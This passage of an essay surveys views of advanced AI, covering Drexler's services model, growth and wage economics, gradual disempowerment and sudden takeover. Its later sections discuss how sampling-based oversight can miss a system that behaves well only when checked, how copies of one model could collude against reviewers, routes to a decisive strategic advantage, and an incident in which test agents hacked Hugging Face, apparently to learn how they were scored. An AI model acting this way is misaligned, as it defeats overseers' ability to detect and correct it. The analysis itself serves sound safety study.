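The engineer Eric Drexler developed the most detailed version of this view while working alongside Bostrom at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) calls it comprehensive AI services and describes advanced AI as an expanding set of systems that perform tasks for a client, either a person or another program. No single system has to be able to do everything, but the set as a whole becomes generally intelligent once it includes a service that develops new services on request.

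Drexler starts from the fact that AI is a product of research and development. That work consists of many separate tasks, such as inventing training algorithms, writing benchmarks and designing chips, and none of them requires a system that is good at everything. His argument that AI will speed up its own development has three steps:

1. AI will make it possible to automate all human tasks, a few at a time.
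2. The parts of AI research that people still do are human tasks.
3. AI will therefore make it possible to automate all of AI research.

The first step is a large assumption. In 2019, Drexler could point to programs that already searched for better training settings and network designs, but people still had to define what to search.

Drexler's conclusion is close to Good's intelligence explosion, since he thinks AI could come to develop at a pace that "has no obvious limits". But Good imagined a machine that designs a better machine, while in Drexler's model improvement spreads across the whole technology base and no program has to rewrite itself. For example, a better chip-design program might lead to faster chips, which let another team train a better coding program, which helps a third team.

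Drexler thinks people overlook this possibility because they confuse learning with competence. We call a child intelligent because she learns quickly, and an expert intelligent because he does his job well. An expert who could no longer form long-term memories would still be an expert. Learning and competence usually go together in people, but AI developers routinely separate them.

| | Humans | AI systems |
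|---|---|---|
| Learning and performance | Happen together | Separable |
| Experience | One person's, in sequence | Pooled from many copies at once |
| Learning from experience | Unavoidable | Optional |
| Passing on knowledge | Teaching and study | Downloading |

A maker of self-driving cars, for example, can collect millions of miles of driving data a day from its fleet, train a new version of the software centrally, test it and send it to every car, so the cars themselves don't need to learn.

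This separation makes AI easier to control, because people can test a fixed system before they use it. Drexler's example is a translation service. It might draw on more knowledge of psychology, history and chemistry than any person has, since such knowledge improves translations. But it would use that knowledge only to translate, and would have no reason to acquire money or protect itself.

Agents, which plan and act to achieve goals, are one optional kind of service. Drexler expects people to want some of them, but he sees little reason to build an agent that keeps redesigning itself, because the other services could already supply any ability it might add. He also thinks people can keep making the most important decisions. Competition may force armies and traders to let machines make split-second choices, but people usually have time to evaluate advice about strategy.

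Drexler warns that in a world of AI services, accidents, misuse and economic disruption may arrive sooner than people expect, and that the same services could help someone build a dangerous agent. He hopes that powerful security services would exist by then to contain it. Organisations that use AI services might also pursue resources and power as hard as the machines in Bostrom's scenarios do.

Drexler's model still compares AI with humans in part, since he calls a service "superintelligent-level" by comparing it with people at one task. But the model has no single machine whose overall rank decides everything.

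### One project against the world economy

Robin Hanson objected to the single-machine scenario on economic grounds when Bostrom's book came out in 2014. He accepted that machines would probably become better than people at nearly all mental tasks, and that economic growth might speed up greatly. But he couldn't see how one project, starting with a tiny fraction of the world's resources, could outgrow everyone else within weeks.

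A system that performs well at many tasks, or that is good at inventing, probably needs thousands of good components. Software firms everywhere are already trying to improve such components and sell their improvements to one another. A project that joins this trade helps its rivals, but if it keeps its inventions secret, it gives up revenue that would help it grow. Hanson compared Bostrom's scenario to someone in the year 1000 who hears that industry is coming and imagines a blacksmith creating it by himself and using it to threaten the town.

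The argument turns on the difference between two growth rates, as a simple model shows. Suppose a project starts with a share s of the rest of the world's ability and grows at a continuous rate g. The rest of the world buys or copies its inventions and so grows at a fraction φ of that rate. The project catches up after

T = ln(1/s) / ((1 − φ) × g)

If the project starts with a thousandth of the world's ability and doubles that ability every month, it catches up in about ten months when nobody else benefits. If the rest of the world grows 90% as fast, catching up takes more than eight years.

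Ideas in AI have spread quickly so far. In September 2024, OpenAI announced its first reasoning model, a language model trained to write out its thinking before it answers. The following January, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model that anyone could download. A four-month lead is a small advantage if abilities double every year, but a 16-fold one if they double every month. Hanson's objection is therefore weaker in the kind of explosion Bostrom describes than at today's pace.

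Rivals also need enough computers to use an idea once they have it, and the leading projects are no longer small. In 2014 Hanson thought software might take centuries to rival human abilities, which now looks much too slow. His objection doesn't depend on that estimate, because it is about one project's lead over others, not how fast they all advance.

### New social units of cognition

Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, make a broader claim in the journal *Science*. They think the idea of one mind improving itself to godlike intelligence is "almost certainly wrong in its most fundamental assumption". In their account, earlier intelligence explosions didn't come from better individual brains. Each created a new social unit that could think:

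- Primate intelligence increased with the size of social groups.
- Language let people build on what earlier generations knew without working it all out again.
- Writing, law and bureaucracy let institutions coordinate over longer periods than any of their members could.

They give the example of a Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts without understanding what the accounting system did for the wider economy. In that sense, the system was more intelligent than he was.

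The primate example fits badly because, according to the theory behind it, living in larger groups led to larger brains. That would be an improvement in individual minds, even if its cause was social. Language and writing are much better examples, and they are consistent with the research on collective brains.

Evans and colleagues expect AI to continue the sequence, with intelligence growing the way a city does. Language models learn from the accumulated record of human communication. People now work with them in shifting combinations, with one person directing many agents or one AI system serving many people. An agent with a hard problem can copy itself, give each copy part of the work and combine the results.

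They therefore recommend putting as much effort into institutions for agents as into the agents themselves. A courtroom works because "judge", "attorney" and "jury" are well-defined roles, whoever fills them. A labour department's AI system might likewise have the role of auditing a company's hiring algorithm for discrimination.

These are explosions in a different sense from Good's. Writing and the first bureaucracies appeared between 10,000 BC and AD 1, when world output, by De Long's estimates, took about 1,770 years to double. A new social unit of cognition can transform human life while growth stays slow for thousands of years. Evans and colleagues may be right about where the next transformation will come from, but their history doesn't show how fast it will be.

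### The society-of-thought study

Their main evidence from AI is a study that two of them helped to write, *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*. In it, Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) propose that reasoning models outperform ordinary language models because they simulate a conversation among several perspectives, which question and correct one another.

They gave 8,262 problems in logic, mathematics, science and other subjects to two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, and to ordinary models of the same families. Another AI system, Gemini 2.5 Pro, then checked the written reasoning for signs of conversation. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often these signs appeared in the reasoning models' answers than in the ordinary models' answers, after allowing for the problem and the length of the text.

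| Behaviour | DeepSeek-R1 | QwQ-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Asking and answering a question | 34.5 | 45.9 |
| Changing perspective | 21.3 | 37.8 |
| Reconciling different views | 19.1 | 34.4 |

Gemini also divided the reasoning into separate voices. It found five in the reasoning about one chemistry problem, including a sceptical checker and an expert at recalling similar reactions. To test its accuracy, Kim and colleagues gave it 1,196 human debates with the speakers' names removed. Its estimates of the number of speakers correlated at 0.86 with the true number.

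This shows that Gemini can count voices when several people are speaking, but not that a model's reasoning contains several voices or anything like them. A careful person working alone would leave similar signs if she wrote "wait, that can't be right" in the margin of her work.

Kim and colleagues next tested cause and effect in a small model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1. They found a pattern of internal activity that appears with expressions of surprise such as "Oh!", then strengthened it while the model played Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. For example, a player given 25, 30, 3 and 4 can reach 32 with (30 − 25 + 3) × 4.

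Strengthening the surprise pattern raised accuracy on 1,024 problems from 27.1% to 54.8%, while pushing it in the opposite direction lowered accuracy to 23.8%. This is good evidence that the pattern improves reasoning in the game.

The evidence for conversation in general is much weaker. Strengthening a randomly chosen conversational pattern improved accuracy by only about four points more than strengthening a random non-conversational one. Strengthening the surprise pattern also made the model check its answers far more often. In the study's statistical analysis, checking, backtracking and planning account for a little over a fifth of the gain, and the rest is unexplained.

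Finally, they trained a small model on Countdown, rewarding it for correct answers and formatting but never for dialogue. Its accuracy rose from near zero to about 58%, and its reasoning came to include more self-questioning and conflicting ideas. Models first trained on example dialogues learned faster than models first trained on monologues about the same problems, reaching about 38% accuracy after 40 training steps, compared with 28%. In another family of models, the figures after 150 steps were 40% and 18%. However, in the first family, a model without this initial training eventually caught up with the one trained on dialogues.

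In their essay, Evans and colleagues write that conversational structure "causally accounts" for reasoning models' advantage on hard tasks, but the evidence supports only a weaker claim. The interventions used small models, mostly on an arithmetic game, while the findings about large models and hard problems are correlational.

The study supports claims about civilisation even less. The voices in a model's reasoning all draw on one model's knowledge, while the members of a society know different things, own different tools and teach successors who outlive them. If one model can hold a useful debate with itself, a developer may get some of the benefits of a society from a single model. Kim and colleagues don't take sides on whether the reasoning is a discussion among simulated people or a single mind simulating one.

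### AI as a social technology

Farrell and Shalizi (2026), in *AI as Social Technology*, also reject the idea of AI as a single mind, but they disagree with Evans and colleagues about what AI is. They say the real Singularity began two centuries ago with the Industrial Revolution, which depended on new ways of organising people as well as on steam and electricity. They see AI as another social technology, like markets, bureaucracies and democracy, that changes how people deal with one another. On this view, someone who asks a language model for advice is indirectly in contact with the people who wrote its training text.

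Evans has contributed to both lines of thought. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (2025), which he wrote with colleagues including Farrell and Gopnik, argues that people shouldn't regard large models primarily as intelligent agents. His later essay instead describes a future society in which most minds are non-biological. Farrell and Shalizi still call it a category error to treat large models as self-motivated agents in the making.

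Farrell and Shalizi build on the work of Herbert Simon, a founder of both AI and the study of organisations. Simon argued that people have limited minds and so rely on institutions to simplify a complicated world. A price, for instance, reduces everything about making a product to one number. Farrell and Shalizi call such summaries coarse-grainings. Every summary discards information, and the choice of what to discard helps some people and harms others.

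In nineteenth-century Chicago, traders sorted grain into a few broad grades so that buyers didn't have to inspect it. Grain elevator owners learned to mix good grain with poor until the mixture just qualified for a better grade. Farmers felt they were being robbed but found it hard to explain how.

Farrell and Shalizi apply the idea to government. They expect AI to be very useful for some administrative work, such as translating between the jargons of different armed services or combining records scattered across many offices. But they give three reasons why it won't replace bureaucracy:

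- **Conflicting goals.** During the Depression, an American public-works agency had to choose between stimulating the economy and giving immediate help to the unemployed. No calculation can decide how much of one goal is worth giving up for the other.
- **Unusual cases.** Training makes statistical models good on average, at some cost in rare situations. An official who meets a strange case can learn that a rule needs changing, while an algorithm may confidently misclassify it.
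- **Manipulation.** Local officials in China have distorted economic statistics to impress their superiors. If the superiors relied on AI-written reports, local officials could distort the documents behind those reports.

The point about conflicting goals is the strongest because it applies however intelligent a machine becomes. It shows that people will keep disagreeing about what governments should do, but not that government officials must be human. Human officials have no formula for choosing between conflicting goals either, and a machine could make rough compromises as they do. The problem of unusual cases is a matter of degree, since a machine that handles rare cases worse than common ones could still handle both better than a human official.

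Farrell and Shalizi's account can help identify who gains and who loses when an AI summary replaces an older one. Neither an intelligence ranking nor a growth rate would show this. Their account doesn't help decide whether growth will be 3% or 30%, because they decline to predict the future.

### Whether agents will replace services

The main objection to Drexler's services model is that agents may work better. Scott Alexander (2019), in *Book Review: Reframing Superintelligence*, found much of the model persuasive but had four doubts about it. One was that a system that only gives advice has to wait for people to evaluate its advice and act on it. If an agent would get better results, there will be pressure to build one.

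Some tasks, such as planning a defence against nuclear attack, have few past examples to learn from and seem to need general knowledge of the world. Drexler agrees but thinks a system with such knowledge can still be a service. Agents might also be easier to train. If developers let systems practise in simulated worlds, goals and drives might develop along with general reasoning. Thinking well may also require some agency, because a good researcher has to choose what to read and which part of a problem to work on first.

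Alexander reached no firm conclusion. People he consulted still thought superintelligent agents were more likely than superintelligent services, and many referred him to an essay by the writer Gwern on why AI tools tend to turn into agents.

One reader of the review suggested that a tool becomes an agent when it keeps learning from the effects of its own output and its model of the world includes itself. He expected this to happen first in financial trading. A doctoral student researching the problem replied that feedback alone doesn't give a system the goal of influencing the world, and that designers can build systems that optimize only for immediate results. He still thought unintended agency was worth worrying about.

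The review also understates how much automation Drexler expects. Alexander writes that human researchers would still have to apply what AI research services discover, and that automating every part of the research would be nobody's first choice. But Drexler treats nearly complete automation as the natural result of advanced AI. A world of services could therefore change just as fast as a world with one self-improving agent.

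How well separate services compete with a single general system depends partly on how reliably they pass work to one another. Suppose a job has 20 steps, specialists get each step right 99.5% of the time, and each of the 20 hand-offs succeeds 99% of the time. The specialists finish the job correctly about 74% of the time. A generalist that gets each step right 98% of the time, with no hand-offs, finishes correctly about 67% of the time. But if hand-offs succeed only 98% of the time, the specialists' rate falls to about 60%, and the generalist does better. Small changes in reliability can therefore decide which design is better, and the answer may differ between industries.

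### General models and many agents

By 2026, the usual arrangement combines the two pictures, with developers building a few general models and deploying them as many agents with different jobs. Drexler had expected more specialised systems, as he acknowledged when he revisited his report after OpenAI released GPT-4. A single language model could translate, summarise, write code and answer medical questions. He concluded that general ability makes specialisation easier, because developers can adapt one model to many narrow roles.

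He also conceded that general agents might be easier to build than he had thought, and that someone would probably build them even though services had made them less valuable. He presented his services model as an addition to existing worries about agents, which he assumed were important.

Drexler's account of how AI improves has held up better. When Claude leads a quarter of Anthropic's research and development, a released model is helping people and other tools build the next one, without needing to rewrite itself. But much of this happens inside one company with one family of models, which is closer to Bostrom's single project than Drexler's description of a whole technology base would suggest.

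Alexander was right that there would be pressure to build agents. Evans and colleagues mention OpenClaw, an open-source platform for agents that stay active on a computer, and Moltbook, a social network on which agents interact. Google's claim that a team of agents built an operating system shows that large companies want such teams too. Still, a team of agents dividing up a job looks more like Drexler's network than like one all-purpose mind.

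A network isn't automatically safer than a single mind, though. Drexler argued that people could prevent AI systems from colluding if the systems had different knowledge and roles, competed to find one another's mistakes, and didn't remember their past interactions. A team of copies of one model that share files and memory may have different roles but meet few of the other conditions.

Suppose five AI reviewers each miss one harmful action in ten. If their mistakes are independent, all five miss the same action only once in 100,000 cases. If they are copies with the same blind spot, all five miss the same one in ten, so the extra four add nothing. Worse, copies that share an aim their operators don't want could divide up the work and act together, and each additional agent would then make the group more powerful. The courtroom that Evans and colleagues recommend has the same weakness, because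 its separate roles protect a defendant only if the judge, lawyers and jury can disagree.

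## Questions that still need a comparison with humans

The fourth premise of the better-than-human model is that the main consequences of machine intelligence follow from the size of the gap between machines and people. Descriptions of a whole civilisation leave out that gap. People also care about who is in control, which a civilisation's total output doesn't show.

### The same growth under different control

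Three hypothetical worlds have the same technology, and output in each grows by 30% a year for 20 years. At the start, people decide how to use everything the economy produces. In world A, they still do at the end. In world B, the share they control falls by 20% a year, and in world C it falls by 25% a year, while machines control the rest.

| World | Total output after 20 years | Share people control | Amount people control |
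|---|---|---|---|
| A | 190 times | 100% | 190 times |
| B | 190 times | 1.2% | 2.2 times |
| C | 190 times | 0.3% | 0.6 times |

(The second and fourth columns compare the amounts with those at the start.)

Worlds B and C differ only slightly in how fast the human share falls. In B, the amount that people control grows by 4% a year, since 1.3 × 0.8 = 1.04. In C it shrinks by 2.5% a year, since 1.3 × 0.75 = 0.975.

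*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "relative disempowerment" for outcomes like world B, where people are richer than before but no longer have much say in what the economy does. In "absolute disempowerment", people struggle to meet basic needs in a world that is rich by ordinary measures. World C could end that way, especially if machines bid up the price of land and energy.

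The machines could be equally intelligent in all three worlds, so neither the growth rate nor the intelligence gap determines what happens to people. We can learn more from narrower comparisons between machines and people.

### Wages and the cost of replacing a worker

Paul Christiano expected three impacts from human-level AI, and he considered the second, falling wages, the most certain. He thought the people who still worked would mostly do jobs in which others specifically want a human. He hoped everyone else would stay relatively rich because people would own some of the machines.

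The economics writer Noah Smith is more optimistic about jobs. In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2024), he argues that people could keep well-paid work even if AI became better than them at everything. He relies on comparative advantage, the principle that producers should do the work for which they give up the least other work.

In his example, an AI system can use a given amount of computing power to provide either a medical appointment worth $1,000 or engineering work worth $2,000. A human doctor can provide an appointment worth $200. The AI system's appointment is worth five times as much, but providing it means giving up $2,000 of engineering, so the system's owner will use it for engineering and the human doctor will keep her patients.

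This works only while computing power is scarce. If one AI appointment does as much good as five with a human doctor, the doctor can charge at most a fifth of the price of the AI appointment.

| Cost of the computing power for one AI appointment | Most the human doctor can charge |
|---|---|
| $2,000 | $200, the full value of her work |
| $500 | $100 |
| $50 | $10 |

The doctor is as skilled in the last row as in the first, and medicine may still be her comparative advantage. She can use comparative advantage to choose a job, but she can't work out from it whether that job will pay for her food.

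Smith replies that the cost of using AI won't collapse, because a richer society will keep finding more valuable uses for computing power. When he reposted *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* two years later, he stressed that his argument needs some limit that applies to AI but not to people, such as a shortage of chips or a restriction on data centres. If the only limit is energy, the owners of AI could outbid people for it. Something similar happened to horses. They were still good at pulling things when motor vehicles arrived, but the land and labour needed to keep them had become more valuable elsewhere.

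Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, an essay for Epoch AI, explains how plentiful machines could push wages down. He uses a standard formula for an economy's output:

Y = A × L^a × K^b × W^c

Here Y is output, A is technology, L is labour, K is capital such as factories and roads, and W is land. The exponents add up to 1. In a competitive market, the wage is what one more worker adds to output, which equals a × Y / L.

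Suppose a is 0.6, b is 0.3 and c is 0.1, and AI workers exactly as good as human workers increase the labour supply a hundredfold.

| What grows | Output | Wage |
|---|---|---|
| Labour, 100-fold | 16 times | 0.16 times |
| Labour and capital, 100-fold each | 63 times | 0.63 times |
| The same, and technology doubles | 126 times | 1.26 times |

In the first row, wages fall by 84% even though no machine is better than a person at anything. This is a serious problem for the fourth premise.

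The last row shows why Barnett thinks wages may rise for many years after AI can do every job. But he expects technological progress to slow eventually, while land stays scarce. When only humans work, wages can't stay below what a person needs to live, because starvation would reduce the supply of workers. Machines that need less energy than a person would remove that floor. Barnett guesses that wages have a one in three chance of falling below subsistence within 20 years, and a two in three chance within 100.

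The economist Pascual Restrepo reaches a less alarming conclusion about wages in *We Won't be Missed* (2025). He assumes that AI can do all work if it has enough computing power, and that computing power keeps growing. Wages then settle at the cost of the computing needed to do the same work. He expects them to be higher on average than before such AI existed, but they stop rising with output, so labour's share of income falls towards zero.

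His model also shows where the usual argument from comparative advantage fails. If people specialised in some essential task and left the rest to AI, the amount of that task done would stay fixed while everything else expanded. The shortage would soon hold back the whole economy, so AI has to do that task as well.

Restrepo and Barnett disagree mainly about land. In Restrepo's model, the economy can keep growing by adding computing power alone, while in Barnett's it eventually runs short of land, which is in fixed supply.

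Restrepo's figures also give a rough idea of how far off a vanishing labour share may be. He puts the world's computing capacity at about 10^21 operations per second and one human brain at 10^16 to 10^18. Computing capacity would have to double 16 to 23 more times to match eight billion brains, and his formula would not limit labour's share of income to half until then.

People may keep some jobs for longer because physical work is expensive to automate. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) adds this cost to Restrepo's model and argues that if walking and handling objects take far more computing than mathematics, people could go on doing essential physical tasks for a long time and keep a substantial share of income. Societies could also reserve some jobs for humans, such as those of priests and judges. In the simulations in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), automation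 first raises wages and then makes them collapse as it nears completion, but reserving enough jobs can prevent the collapse.

Whether a machine can replace someone also depends on who that person works with. In *Organizing Intelligence*, Imas, Koh and Legg (2026) imagine a coder who scores 9 at coding and 1 at writing, and a writer with the opposite scores. They combine the two skills with a harmonic mean, which gives more weight to the lower score, so each person scores 1.8 alone. A team with equal numbers of each averages 5 on both skills, so its combined score is 5.

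An AI system that scored 4 on both skills would have a combined score of 4, more than twice that of any member of the team. But it would still lose to the team, and adding copies wouldn't help because every copy has the same weaknesses. A machine can therefore beat each of a firm's employees on an overall measure without being able to replace the firm. (The comparison assumes that both sides cost the same and work together equally well.)

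Imas and colleagues find that very large AI firms could suddenly replace human ones if AI agents learned to work together much better than people do. When AI instead replaces people one by one within mixed firms, employment changes gradually.

### Whether people can check the work

Oversight depends on whether people can judge a system's work, which is often easier than doing it. Finding two numbers that multiply to give 8,051 takes most people a while, but anyone with a calculator can check that 83 × 97 is right. A plan for a country's next twenty years is much harder to check, even if the machine that wrote it is only slightly better at planning than the officials who read it. A small gap in ability can therefore be more dangerous in one field than a large gap is in another.

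The amount of work matters too. Christiano asked readers to imagine a minority of seven billion people trying to manage the equivalent of seven trillion knowledge workers, and then seventy trillion. Even if all seven billion people spent eight hours a day managing, each of the seven trillion workers would get about 29 seconds of attention a day. He thought human management would become less plausible as the number of workers grew and machines got better at planning.

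However, people don't have to watch everything a system does. Suppose inspectors look at a random 1% of its actions and recognise 80% of the bad ones they see. If the system takes 300 bad actions, they have a 91% chance of catching at least one. If they recognise only 5% of the bad actions they see, the chance falls to 14%.

Sampling can expose a persistent fault if the inspectors can recognize it. It is much less useful against a single disastrous action, which even the better inspectors would miss more than 99% of the time. A system that could tell when someone was checking might also behave well only during checks.

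Inspectors can use AI to help them, but then they need a way to know that it doesn't share the faults of the system it checks. They also face commercial pressure. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that insist on strict human oversight to lose business to companies that don't. The software company that told its engineers to double their output has already handed much of its code review to AI.

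### Losing control gradually

Whether people can control AI systems depends on how strong those systems are relative to the people and institutions that might oppose them. Comparing a system with a single person understates the opposition, because a government that wants to stop a dangerous system can call on thousands of specialists, the police, the courts and AI systems of its own. Humanity's combined ability is a better benchmark, but people rarely all act together. A system with much less ability than that might still prevail against opponents who are divided or don't know what it is doing.

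The third impact Christiano described was that human values may no longer be the only goals shaping the future. People push the future in a consistent direction because they want particular things and act to get them. Most other things that affect what the world will look like in fifty years, such as earthquakes and rubbish in landfill sites, don't push it in any consistent direction. Christiano found this reassuring, since it means the future should turn out roughly as people want if they survive.

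Christiano used PepsiCo as an example. Today it would be surprising if the company controlled 30% of the world's resources and used them for a mission that no human cared about, because it is made up of people who must by law act for other people. If machines ran it, the company could pursue profit, or anything else, without anyone wanting the result. Christiano considered this impact more speculative than faster growth or lower wages, and easier to prevent through coordination, but more important in the long run.

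Kulveit and colleagues develop this into a detailed account of how people could lose influence without a sudden takeover. They argue that economies, cultures and governments serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems need human workers, soldiers and taxpayers. In the United States, about 60% of output goes to labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of output. Governments that live off oil revenue already need their citizens less, and they tend to be less responsive to them.

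This can happen without any single system being superhuman in general. Firms, ministries and households replace people with machines one role at a time, for ordinary reasons such as cost. The machines must eventually compete with people in nearly every role, so a comparison with humans is still needed, but separately for each job.

Trying to protect people in one area can weaken them in another. For example, if AI takes most jobs and the state supports everyone with payments, the state no longer depends on its citizens' taxes and gains economic power over them.

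The main published objection is that people would still own capital. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes, argues that if machines earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. These owners can have AI invest for them, and governments can tax any AI that does earn money. The likely result is extreme inequality between people. Humans as a whole would lose power only if AI systems failed to do what their owners wanted, which the author considers a more familiar danger.

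This objection shows that world A may be less pleasant than it looks, since "people" could control all of its output even if only a few hundred of them had any say. It gives less reason to think those few would keep control, because ownership means little unless a state enforces it. Defenders of the gradual account compare such owners to the British king, who can't decide how to spend the taxes that officials still collect in his name. Critics answer that kings didn't lose their power peacefully, and that Charles I fought a war over it and was executed.

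Another view in the notes is that people could deal with gradual problems as they appeared, especially with capable AI to advise them. *gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches* replies that each such answer relies on some other part of society staying under human control. For example, an economist may trust the state to regulate the economy, and someone else may trust culture to keep the state in check, but the economy, the state and culture are all coming to rely less on people at the same time.

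Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that accounts of societies sliding gradually towards catastrophe describe only the feedback that makes matters worse. They show hardly any opposition, although people have often organised against technologies they disliked. He thinks the expectation of advanced AI could cause upheaval before the AI arrives, much as a rumour that a bank is failing can make it fail.

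He is probably right that people will resist, and the rise in wages that some models predict would give them time to organise. But strikes and tax revolts work because someone needs the workers or the taxes. Resistance would therefore be most effective early on, when the problem is hardest to see. Kulveit and colleagues suggest ways to make it more visible, such as measuring AI's share of output separately from those of labour and capital, and tracking how much money AI systems spend without supervision. These figures would let us distinguish worlds A, B and C long before the twentieth year.

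### Losing control suddenly

Bostrom and Yudkowsky have the best argument for comparing minds directly. They worry about an agent with goals that conflict with ours and more skill than its opponents at strategy, persuasion or breaking into computers. It could take over what others had built, so it wouldn't have to build a bigger economy than everyone else's. It would need a lead large enough to let it dominate the world, which Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage.

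This might not show up in growth statistics beforehand. If an agent's activities made up 0.001% of world output and grew tenfold in a year, they would add less than 0.01 percentage points to growth. Nobody could have predicted the atomic bomb from figures on total output, because the Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion and the American economy produced more than $200 billion in 1945 alone.

The argument assumes that the agent can turn clever plans into physical power quickly. The rocket engineer stranded on an island couldn't do this, but an agent on the internet can reach people, money and machines from the start. It still has to find enough people who respond to its messages or enough systems with weak security, and keep using what it gains after the owners notice.

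The comparison also assumes that the agent's opponents have no equally capable systems. If several companies own such systems, the agent has to outwit those systems as well as the people. Hanson's point that inventions spread between rivals suggests this could happen, but the other systems would not protect people if they joined the agent.

So far, AI agents have often worked together badly. Imas and colleagues cite experiments in which adding agents lowered performance by 39 to 70% on tasks that required planning a sequence of steps. But agents can cooperate well enough to do harm. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. METR investigated the following month and found that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents had joined the attack.

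The agents seem mainly to have been trying to find out how the test was scored, which is far from trying to take over the world. But the attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and OpenAI didn't find out until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. A sudden takeover would require an agent to stay hidden, or at least ahead of any response, long enough to make resistance useless.

How long is enough depends on the defenders as well as the agent. If hospitals, banks and power companies secure their computers better and notice intruders sooner, an agent must be more capable to do the same damage.
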